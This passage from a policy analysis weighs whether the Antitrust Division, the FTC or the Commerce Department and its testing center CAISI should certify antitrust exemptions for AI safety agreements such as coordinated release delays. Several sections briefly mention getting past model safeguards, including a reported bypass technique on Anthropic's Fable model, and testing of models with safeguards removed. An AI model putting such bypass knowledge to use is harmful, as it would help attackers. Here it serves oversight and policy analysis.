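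The pandemic letters are the best evidence that the Division could certify a coordinated delay in time, but they were comparatively easy to issue. Health officials had already established that there was an emergency, whereas the Division would have to spend some of its seven days deciding whether one existed. The suppliers also wanted to get more goods to customers, which antitrust lawyers favor, while a coordinated delay keeps goods from them.

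The Antitrust Division would also need enough staff. It issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, but most often one or two a year after 2005, according to Lathrop GPM's *Antitrust Division's Expedited Review of Business Conduct Related to COVID-19*. The busiest recent year was 2020, with nine. The program was then dormant until July 8, 2026, when Dina Kallay, a deputy to the Assistant Attorney General, invited companies to apply again. Morrison Foerster warns that staff shortages could push the wait for a letter beyond six months. The Division seems well able to handle one-off emergency letters, but a steady flow of AI agreements, each with renewals and amendments, would be much more work than the program has had in decades.

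### Research venture filings

The Division also receives filings under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Companies that form a research venture have 90 days after signing to tell the Justice Department and the FTC who belongs to it and what it is for. The government then publishes a short notice in the Federal Register. Neither agency approves the venture. The filing itself triggers the act's limit on damages, which covers only the conduct that the members described.

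Joint safety testing fits the act fairly well, since it covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. A coordinated delay doesn't fit, because the act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their own products. It also excludes restrictions on what members produce outside the venture, and restrictions on their other research unless these protect trade secrets. Agreements to stop training a model or to hold back a finished one therefore fall outside the act. If developers added a delay to a genuine testing venture, the act would still protect only the testing.

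The filings therefore give the Division practice in receiving notices but very little in judging them.

### The missing guidelines

Developers might need fewer letters if the Division published its general view of safety agreements. The Division and the FTC withdrew their 2000 collaboration guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They said the guidelines no longer reflected the case law and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-In-A-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026). They also objected that the guidelines' safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, and Melissa Holyoak dissented, and Holyoak warned that businesses would be "grasping in the dark".

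Under new leadership, the agencies largely agreed with the dissenters. In the joint inquiry opened on February 23, 2026, DOJ and FTC officials wrote that the withdrawal had "left the industry without guidance in this important area". They asked for comments on new technologies, including algorithmic pricing and the sharing of information and data.

Some commenters raised AI safety. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, asked for more certainty about joint AI research and about coordination on standards and safety testing. ICLE cited the limits of OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests and quoted Anthropic as saying that clearer rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards".

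The remedies ICLE proposed would do less for AI safety than its examples suggest. ICLE wants the agencies to restore the old 20% market-share safety zone, which ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) also supports, and to add a 25% zone for research. The largest developers would probably exceed both limits. They would benefit more if the agencies reaffirmed their 2014 position on cyber threats, as ICLE also requests, because companies could then share technical warnings whatever their market share. None of ICLE's proposals would protect a coordinated delay, since even the 20% zone excludes agreements that are illegal per se.

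The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines as of early December 2026. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still working on the guidelines. In September, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That is understandable, but the enforcers and the companies may each be waiting for the other to go first. OpenAI, at least, is not waiting, and its policy chief has compared its safety work with rivals to cooperation among airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

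### Nobody to test the models

The Division employs lawyers and economists but doesn't appear to have a team that tests AI models. If three developers told the Division that their models could help a beginner attack a hospital, it could read their test reports but couldn't repeat the tests, so it would depend on the applicants for the most important fact.

The Division can borrow expertise, as it does whenever it reviews an industry it doesn't know. In 2020, for example, its lawyers didn't have to work out how many masks hospitals needed. Congress could have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, assess the danger while the Division looked at competition. Congress would first have to loosen the Schiff–Banks bill's limits on how the Division may use a notice.

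The Antitrust Division could borrow technical expertise, but someone would still have to decide whether the danger justified the loss of competition, and Division lawyers have no more practice at that than anyone else. Their advantage in assessing competition may also be shrinking. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that the Division's chief, some months before leaving, said that job applicants no longer needed the strong record it used to require.

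### Whether prosecutors would approve anything

Prosecutors build their reputations by winning cases. The Antitrust Division would be embarrassed if it approved an agreement that turned out to be a cartel, and the mistake would be easy to trace. If it refused to allow a delay and an attack followed, people would mostly blame the attacker or the developer. Its officials therefore have good reason to refuse, or to keep asking for more documents until the applicants give up.

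The Division's letters suggest that its lawyers are less rigid than this. In 2013 they said they had no present intention to challenge a joint venture that would leave a Connecticut airport with a single provider of flight support services. In 2020 they accepted Avanci's platform for licensing 5G patents jointly, relying on the patent owners' freedom to license separately as a safeguard. Congress could also discourage stalling by treating silence after a deadline as approval.

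But in both cases the Division had concluded that competition was unlikely to suffer. To certify a coordinated delay, it would often have to find that customers would lose something and approve the agreement anyway. Congress could require its lawyers to do that by statute, though it would go against most of their training. The Division would probably do well at certifying information sharing and joint testing, where the right question is the one it usually asks, whether competition is likely to suffer, but it would be reluctant to certify delays.

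### Approving what it may later prosecute

Developers would have to give a full account of their dealings to the Justice Department, the only office that can bring criminal charges over them. The department would keep the account even if it refused the certificate. Congress can deal with this fairly easily by writing a certification statute that restricts the use of honest applications, as the Schiff–Banks bill does for notices. The statute would need an exception for companies that lied, since otherwise a false application would hide the evidence of a cartel.

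Approving an agreement would also create a conflict for the Division, because its leaders would have to admit a mistake before they could challenge it. Separate teams for approvals and prosecutions would help a little, but both would answer to the same Assistant Attorney General. Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence* reports that senators questioned the latest nominee for that post, Adam Candeub, about his independence. Short-lived certificates would probably help more. If approval lapsed after 60 days, the Division could end a bad agreement by declining to renew it, without admitting a mistake.

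If the Justice Department both certified agreements and enforced antitrust law, its lawyers would know exactly what they had approved and be well placed to notice when companies went beyond it. Companies that knew this might be more careful. It is harder to predict whether developers would apply at all. They might be more willing to go to the FTC, which knows much of the same law and cannot bring criminal charges itself.

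## The case for the Federal Trade Commission after it lost its independence

Until June 2026, the FTC's independence was a better argument for giving it the job than its lack of criminal powers. By law, the president could not fire its commissioners over a decision he disliked, though he could always fire the head of the Antitrust Division. That protection would have been valuable to officials deciding whether some of the country's richest companies may stop competing for a while. The Supreme Court has since struck it down, so the FTC's supporters must rely on their other arguments.

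### Five votes instead of one

The FTC has seats for five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). They decide by majority vote, and any commissioner who is outvoted can publish a dissent. At the Antitrust Division, one Assistant Attorney General decides, and outsiders rarely learn what alternative was considered.

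In *Keynote Remarks*, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter (2026), a Democratic commissioner until 2025, uses a 2019 case to show what dissents are for. The FTC's Republican majority settled a privacy case against Facebook for $5 billion, and she and another Democrat dissented because they thought the terms were too weak to deter the company. They had seen the confidential evidence and would have reported any sign of corruption, so the public could be fairly confident that there was none. Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chair, has also praised dissents, and wrote more than 400 pages of them while in the minority.

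Dissents would be particularly useful for AI certificates because much of the evidence would be secret. If the FTC approved a 60-day hold, a dissenting commissioner could tell the public that the danger looked exaggerated without describing how the models attack a hospital network. Customers couldn't check the test results, but they would know that someone who had read them was unconvinced.

Having to win votes can also improve a decision. When the FTC ruled against the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing company, the Democratic chair worked to win over a Republican commissioner. According to Slaughter, the appeals court later adopted much of that Republican's reasoning. A bipartisan approval is also more likely to survive an election, which would matter if developers wanted a certificate lasting years.

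### Two kinds of expertise

The FTC is the only federal body that handles competition, consumer protection and data protection together. The American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur's Report* (2026) attributes this point to William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, who made it at an August 2026 conference. The combination suits AI safety agreements fairly well, because competition lawyers know how to look for a cartel and consumer protection lawyers routinely ask companies for evidence behind their product claims. A developer's statement that its model is too dangerous to sell is an unusual product claim, but it needs the same scrutiny.

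The FTC has also heard many arguments that competitors must cooperate for the public good. In its case against the American Medical Association, it found that concern for quality did not justify letting physicians and their associations set fees.

The FTC can demand information from whole industries, including companies it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their AI investments and partnerships. A certifier with this power could ask a developer outside the agreement about its release plans instead of relying only on the applicants. But the FTC gave the companies 45 days to answer, and its staff took about a year to publish a report. Congress would need to set much shorter deadlines.

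The FTC is weaker than the Justice Department at punishing abuse. It has no criminal powers, and it has lost several court cases about its civil powers. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma*, a federal appeals court held that the FTC could not sue in federal court unless the conduct was continuing or about to occur. Tom Dahdouh, a former FTC official, told the conference that this is a particular problem for collusion, which has often ended before the FTC hears about it. If three developers swapped price plans during a certified delay and then stopped, the FTC might have to use its slower in-house process or ask the Justice Department for help.

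### Advisory opinions and the export register

Companies can already ask the FTC for an advisory opinion on something they plan to do. Under the FTC's rules of practice, the commissioners can answer if the question is novel or of significant public interest, and the staff can handle other requests. An opinion from the commissioners gives better protection than a business review letter. The commissioners can withdraw it, but the FTC promises not to proceed against a company that relied on it in good faith, disclosed all the relevant facts, and stopped promptly when told. A staff opinion carries no such promise. Neither kind binds the Justice Department or private plaintiffs.

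The rules also discourage requests that the FTC could answer only after extensive investigation or testing. That would exclude many questions about how dangerous a new AI model is, so Congress would have to change the procedure.

The FTC's most relevant experience probably comes from health care. In 2002 its staff reviewed MedSouth, a group of Denver doctors who planned to follow common treatment guidelines, monitor one another's performance and negotiate jointly with insurers. Competing doctors who negotiate prices together usually risk a per se violation. The staff had to judge whether the medical program was real or an excuse for raising fees, and decided not to recommend a challenge. A certifier would have to make a similar judgment about safety agreements. But MedSouth's patients stood to benefit from better care, whereas the customers who lose access to a delayed AI model may not be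 the people the delay protects.

The FTC also keeps a register under the Webb–Pomerene Act of 1918, which gives American exporters an antitrust exemption for selling abroad together. They can agree on export prices, but they must not restrain trade within the United States or the exports of American competitors outside the group. An association must file its membership and founding documents with the FTC within 30 days of forming, and update them every year. The FTC can investigate an association, recommend changes and refer violations to the Attorney General, but it doesn't approve associations, so the register is closer to the Schiff–Banks bill's notices than to certification. Only a handful of associations have used the register in recent years.

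An FTC certificate would protect developers from the Justice Department only if Congress wrote that protection into the statute. In 1924 the FTC advised silver producers, in its "Silver Letter", that the Webb-Pomerene Act allowed some cooperation with foreign companies. Two decades later, the Justice Department sued alkali exporters that had divided world markets with foreign producers. The exporters argued that the FTC had to act first, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1945, and a lower court later found that they had broken the law.

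### How the FTC lost its independence

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and instead told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by a 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

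That case also began with a fired FTC commissioner. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative appointed by President Hoover, two years into a seven-year term. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that Congress could limit the reasons for removing a commissioner because the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and the agency exercised none of the president's executive power. Congress relied on the decision for 90 years as it created other independent commissions.

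On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that anyone who exercises it for him must be removable at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, and the majority considered all of this executive work.

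Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removing these officials, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that she also predicted "chaos" for lower courts and agencies, because the majority left open how broadly its reasoning applies.

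The Court's reasoning almost certainly applies to any agency that certifies AI safety agreements, because a certificate could take away a customer's right to sue, and deciding who qualifies for one means applying a statute to private companies. A new commission would face the same problem. But the Court accepted that Congress can still create independent bodies that investigate and report to it. Congress might therefore ask an independent panel to publish its view of the danger, as long as an official the president can fire decides whether to issue the certificate.

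### The Federal Reserve exception

The majority suggested that the Federal Reserve might be different. It follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy in the country's early decades without full presidential control. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in her job while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to fire her, citing alleged mortgage fraud as the cause.

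Legal analysts differ on how broadly to read the *Cook* decision. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrow ruling that the government had not given Cook a chance to answer the allegation. The Congressional Research Service describes the decision more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection from removal. The narrower reading seems safer because the case will return to the lower courts.

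The exception is little use to an AI certifier under either reading. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule. The majority's answer depends on history, and no antitrust or AI agency descends from an early national bank.

### What the ruling left behind

The Court struck down only the limit on removal. Roberts noted in a footnote that the Court usually leaves the rest of such a statute in force.

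| Feature of the FTC | After the ruling | How much it would protect a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only for cause | Gone | The president can fire a commissioner over one vote |
| Seven-year terms | Remain | A term no longer guarantees that anyone will finish it |
| No more than three members from one party | Remains | The president can leave the other seats empty |
| Collective votes and public dissents | Remain | A dissenter risks dismissal, and a vote means less if everyone fears the same person |
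| Written reasons and court review | Remain, and Congress can require more | A judge can catch a decision without evidence, but perhaps not before a short delay ends |

The party limit has done little to keep the commission bipartisan. As of early December, its only members appear to be Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. In November Trump nominated a third, Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, and withdrew the nomination of David MacNeil, chief executive of car-mat maker WeatherTech. *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the administration was hurrying to confirm its nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January. There is no sign of a nominee for Slaughter's or Bedoya's former seat.

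A Democratic Senate could refuse to confirm more Republican commissioners until Trump names some Democrats. That might not achieve much, because the FTC needs only a majority of its sitting members to do business, so two commissioners can run the five-seat agency. Trump could also fire the new Democrats once they were in office.

The commission's two Republicans, Ferguson and Meador, can still disagree. Slaughter believes they first split publicly on a case in late July 2026, when each issued a short statement. With only two commissioners, one vote against a certificate would be enough to block it. But when Slaughter briefly returned to work in September 2025, she learned that staff could no longer speak directly to any commissioner except the chair. If that rule still applies, the other commissioner would depend on the chair for information about the agreement.

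### Whether two antitrust agencies are still better than one

Ferguson accepts that his future at the FTC depends on the president, according to MLex (2026). He still argued in September that the FTC should keep enforcing antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the two agencies as now equally beholden to the White House. The FTC would be an awkward choice to certify an exemption that Ferguson distrusts, though Congress could require it to apply the law anyway.

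Some former officials think the FTC's strengths never came mainly from protecting commissioners from being fired. Maureen Ohlhausen, a Republican who once led the agency, told the August conference that most of the benefits Slaughter described came from long-standing habits. Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC policy director, noted that many executive agencies work well even though the president can fire their leaders. Kovacic described a hopeful future in which presidents rarely use their new power to fire commissioners, because courts trust an agency more when its experts make the decisions. A commission with members from both parties could then still offer more open debate than a single prosecutor.

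Kovacic also described a future in which presidents of both parties remove anyone who gets in their way. The empty Democratic seats make the present look closer to that future. A president is least likely to keep to habits of restraint when he cares about the result, and he might care a great deal about which AI companies are allowed to slow down.

Job protection used to matter for commissioners from the president's own party too. In Trump's first term, the FTC's Republican chair, Joe Simons, declined White House requests to act against political speech and kept his job. Slaughter thinks Simons could refuse partly because Trump was not yet willing to ignore the law on removal. A chair who refuses today has no such protection. Slaughter regards some of the FTC's recent settlements as punishment for speech.

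The Justice Department is even more open than the FTC about antitrust settlements. The Tunney Act requires it to answer public comments on proposed settlements and submit them to a judge, who decides whether they serve the public interest. Jon Leibowitz, a Democratic former FTC chair, would extend the act to the FTC, at least while the commission isn't bipartisan. Andrew Gavil, another former FTC official, suggested applying it only when no commissioner dissents. Neither version would automatically cover certificates, but Congress could similarly require a judge to review any certificate that no commissioner from the other party had considered.

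With its present members, the FTC offers little independence that the Justice Department lacks. It does have consumer protection expertise and broad powers to collect information, and it can't prosecute the companies that apply. Filling the minority seats would make it more independent, even without job protection, because a president who fired a commissioner for dissenting from a certificate would draw considerable attention to the dissent.

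### The argument that voters should decide

Many supporters of the ruling would not want an independent certifier. Republicans said the ruling would make government more accountable to voters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, published by the libertarian law firm Pacific Legal Foundation, likewise argues that accountability requires the power to remove officials.

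Coordinated delays support their argument well. Holding back the best AI models could affect the whole economy and the country's military position, and it seems odd to leave that choice to commissioners whom voters can't remove. If the certifier approves a cartel, or refuses a delay and an attack follows, the president can't shift the blame to an independent agency. Roberts added that independent officials don't escape politics, because they tend to answer to Congress instead, citing a 2001 article by Kagan, who dissented in the case.

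But voters can punish a president for a bad certificate only if they hear about it. The evidence for a delay would often be secret, and one approval would be a tiny part of a president's record. A second-term president also can't run again. The accountability argument is therefore stronger for general policy, such as whether to allow coordinated delays at all, than for individual applications, where favoritism is the greater worry.

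A sensible compromise would have elected officials set the standards and officials with more protection from removal apply them. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't give those officials that protection, but it can write stricter standards. It could list the dangers that justify a delay, cap the delay's length and require specific test evidence, leaving less for a president to influence. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wants Congress to take back lawmaking power from agencies generally. Ohlhausen also asked for clearer instructions to the FTC, and cited the children's online privacy law as a good example.

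### Voting rules in place of job protection

Congress could also make it harder for one party to issue a certificate alone. The Congressional Research Service suggests minimum attendance rules and supermajority votes as ways to limit presidential control of commissions. A certificate might need four votes out of five, which would normally require at least one from outside the president's party. The FTC currently has too few members to issue certificates under that rule, so a president who wanted them would have a reason to fill the empty seats. Slaughter has proposed creating similar pressure by barring merger approvals while the commission lacks a quorum.

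Gavil warned that politicians could exploit such rules. A president who disliked safety agreements could block them all by refusing to nominate commissioners, and a hostile Senate could do so by refusing to confirm them. A president could also nominate someone who belonged to the other party in name only and would vote as the president wished. An unrelated fight over appointments might prevent three developers with dangerous models from getting a certificate.

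Even if Congress solved these problems, the commissioners would need to borrow testers from CAISI in the Commerce Department, just as the Antitrust Division would. The president can fire CAISI's leaders at will, but that is no longer much of a reason to prefer the FTC, because since the ruling the president can fire its commissioners at will too.

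## The case for the Commerce Department and its AI testing center

Either antitrust agency would have to borrow AI testers from the Commerce Department, so Congress could save a step by letting Commerce certify the exemptions. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models before the public can use them. If three developers claimed that their next models were too dangerous to release for another 60 days, CAISI might already know whether they were right. Commerce has also certified antitrust exemptions for decades, though only for exporters.

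### What CAISI already knows

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. It has since renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

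Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and an attacker who gets past the refusals can use the model's full ability. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations, and CAISI can run them in classified settings.

CAISI's most useful knowledge for judging a 60-day hold might be about companies outside the agreement, because only someone who has tested several companies' models can say whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. CAISI could also catch a developer that joined to hide that its own model was late. If the unfinished model did badly on hacking tests, the developer would struggle to argue that it was too dangerous to sell.

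CAISI's agreements concentrate on national security, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, toward security threats such as cyberattacks. The Schiff–Banks bill would also cover agreements about people losing control of an AI system. CAISI may be able to test for that risk, but its public record gives less reason for confidence there than on hacking.

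### What CAISI can't do

CAISI has no statute of its own. The Commerce Secretary designated it as the industry's main point of contact for testing, and its access to models depends on voluntary agreements. It can't demand access to a model, order changes or block a release. A future secretary could reorganize it without asking Congress, much as Howard Lutnick, the current secretary, renamed it in 2025.

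NIST's announcement doesn't give the center's staff or budget. For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor. By comparison, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls, has asked for $301 million for enforcement alone, up from $122 million, according to S&P Global (2026). A center with a budget close to the 2024 figure would struggle to test models for every certificate and renewal while continuing its current work.

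Its coverage also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other leading developers and didn't require anyone to publish the results. The May agreements added some of the missing developers, but NIST's announcement doesn't mention Meta or Nvidia. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* counts both among the companies developing frontier models.

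CAISI's staff measure what models can do. They are not specifically trained to judge whether a delay would hurt customers, so Commerce would need the Justice Department for that half of the decision. Congress created a similar arrangement for exporters in 1982.

### The certificate for exporters

Under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, American companies that want to sell abroad together can apply to the Commerce Secretary for an export trade certificate of review. A trade association can apply for its members. Northwest Fruit Exporters, for instance, has a certificate that covers joint sales of apples and cherries. Applicants name the members and describe exactly what they plan to do together, which can include setting export prices.

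The secretary must apply four tests. The plan must not substantially reduce competition within the United States or substantially restrain a competitor's exports. It must not unreasonably raise, lower or stabilize American prices. It must not involve unfair methods of competition against rival exporters. And the applicants must not expect the exported goods to return to the United States for sale. The Attorney General must also agree to the certificate.

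Commerce has 90 days to decide on an application. It can decide sooner if the applicants face a deadline they don't control, but it still has to wait 30 days after announcing the application in the Federal Register. That wait would use up half of a 60-day hold.

A certificate protects its holders from criminal charges and treble damages, as long as they keep to its terms. Customers and competitors can still sue for their actual losses if the conduct fails any of the four tests. Courts presume that certified conduct passes, and a plaintiff who loses must pay the other side's legal costs. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop conduct that threatens "clear and irreparable harm to the national interest".

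This is a sensible compromise between a full exemption and a defense at trial, and Congress could copy it for AI. If Commerce mistakenly approved a cartel, customers could still recover their losses, and honest developers would not be ruined if a judge disagreed with them. The presumption and the risk of having to pay the defendants' legal costs would discourage speculative class actions like *Buist v. Anthropic*.

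The precedent is much weaker evidence of whether Commerce would judge AI safety agreements well. None of the four tests requires a plan to do any good. The secretary approves exporters because they do little harm at home, whereas a coordinated delay deliberately keeps products from American customers and would probably fail the first test. Commerce's experience is also in the wrong part of the department, because the International Trade Administration, not NIST, handles the certificates.

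The Attorney General's veto would be hard to copy for AI agreements. If the Justice Department could refuse a certificate because customers would lose something, developers would face the same reluctance that makes the Antitrust Division a doubtful certifier of delays. Congress could instead have the Attorney General decide only whether a less restrictive plan would do the same job, as with section 708 agreements. Commerce would then decide whether the danger justified the delay, a judgment it has never had to make when certifying apple exporters.

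### Early access and the June executive order

Commerce gained considerable practical power over AI in 2026 without Congress granting it any. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a new "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework behind it, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the system as involuntary preapproval in practice.

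The framework comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order in the Federal Register that President Trump signed on June 2. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design it. Under the framework, which is voluntary, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

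The order gives Commerce a minor role. The three lead agencies only have to consult it, through NIST's director, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count, with the help of a classified test of their hacking skills. Anyone who argues that CAISI is the government's natural judge of dangerous models has to explain why the president gave the main technical decision to the NSA's director.

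Trump also wrote that nothing in that section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models. According to an analysis in Just Security, he could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute anyway. But the promise applies only to the order. Commerce kept its powers under export control law, and Lutnick used them ten days later.

### How Anthropic lost two models for 18 days

Commerce can privately notify a company, through what officials call an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a license to export a particular product. Letting a foreigner use sensitive technology inside the United States can also count as an export. On June 12 Anthropic received a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026),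 an account by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The administration and Anthropic then disagreed about the kind of fact a certifier would have to settle. After warnings from Amazon and others, the administration feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass technique had found only minor flaws that were already known, and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. If that was right, taking Fable offline did very little for security.

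CAISI was well placed to assess the risk. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House hearing that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global. Yet Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that it had received only verbal evidence. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether CAISI had confirmed the danger before Secretary Lutnick acted.

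Kessler also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, and that the law didn't require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary export licenses. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation by the export bureau, and Anthropic's customers regained access the next day.

Commerce's legal authority for this is uncertain. Export control law normally covers transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says that applying it to the mere use of a model is unprecedented. Anthropic complied while objecting. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

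### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Officials handled OpenAI more gently. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but said this should not become the normal way to release models and that GPT-5.6 had not reached the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model had found the beginnings of an attack but not a working one, Fortune (2026) reports. The government evidently wanted more caution than OpenAI's threshold required.

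CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a source told Axios the administration had given a "green light" for a broad release. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that his company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and other officials, but he didn't say what they were.

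The two episodes differ on whether the Commerce Secretary personally approved customers.

| | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How the government restricted it | A license requirement under export control law | A request from two White House offices |
| Start of limited access | June 26 | June 26 |
| Who approved the first users | Lutnick, in a letter with a list attached | The administration, with no official named |
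| General release or end of controls | Controls withdrawn June 30 | July 9 |

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared more than 100 institutions to use Mythos 5, writing, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". It is unclear whether he chose the names or signed a list that his staff had prepared.

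There is no good evidence that he did the same for GPT-5.6. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that only customers approved by the administration could use the model, but it does not name the official responsible. Axios reports that Lutnick discussed the model with Altman and wanted the relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved it. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from informing the government as a courtesy to giving it a veto.

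### What Commerce gained from the experience

The best argument for Commerce from the events of June is speed. Commerce settled its dispute with Anthropic in 18 days, and the government took about two weeks to move GPT-5.6 from a limited release to a general one. Both were much faster than the Antitrust Division usually is in issuing a business review letter. At that pace, certification would leave most of a 60-day hold remaining, especially if CAISI had already begun testing the models.

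But Commerce was fast partly because it skipped most of a certifier's work. It didn't have to decide whether customers were losing too much, hear from smaller competitors, or write an opinion that could survive in court. Anthropic and OpenAI also got far more attention from officials than a routine applicant could expect.

The episodes also suggest a way to delay models without an antitrust exemption. Each company dealt with the government separately, so neither had to reach an agreement with its rival. Lutnick could ask three developers one by one to hold their models for 60 days, and if each only said yes to him, a plaintiff would have trouble proving a conspiracy.

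That works only if the administration wants the delay. Developers worried about a danger that officials dismissed would be no better off. Developers would also take a risk if they agreed among themselves first and then looked for a friendly official to make the request. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved. A certificate would protect developers in that position and would at least put the terms in writing.

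### A testing center that depends on goodwill

Developers can stop sharing their models with CAISI, so it has a reason to keep them happy. If its staff told three of the largest developers that the danger they cited was exaggerated, those developers might take longer to share their next models. Capture is also a risk, as it is for any specialized agency.

Certification would give CAISI more bargaining power over applicants, because Congress could deny antitrust protection to any developer that refused to submit its model for testing. This objection is therefore fairly weak for the companies in the agreement.

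Companies outside the agreement have a stronger incentive to avoid testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. If three developers agree to wait, a fourth that is about to release an equally capable model benefits from their delay, so it has a reason to keep CAISI from learning that the delay would be pointless. If CAISI can test models only when developers invite it to, it could miss the fact most likely to change its decision. It would need a legal right to test the fourth developer's model too, or at least to demand the developer's own results.

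Since June, "goodwill" has also overstated how voluntary the arrangement is. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Fear of another letter may well get CAISI better access, but it would be an odd basis for impartial testing. A court could also remove the threat by ruling that export law doesn't cover the ordinary use of a model.

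### A department that sells American AI abroad

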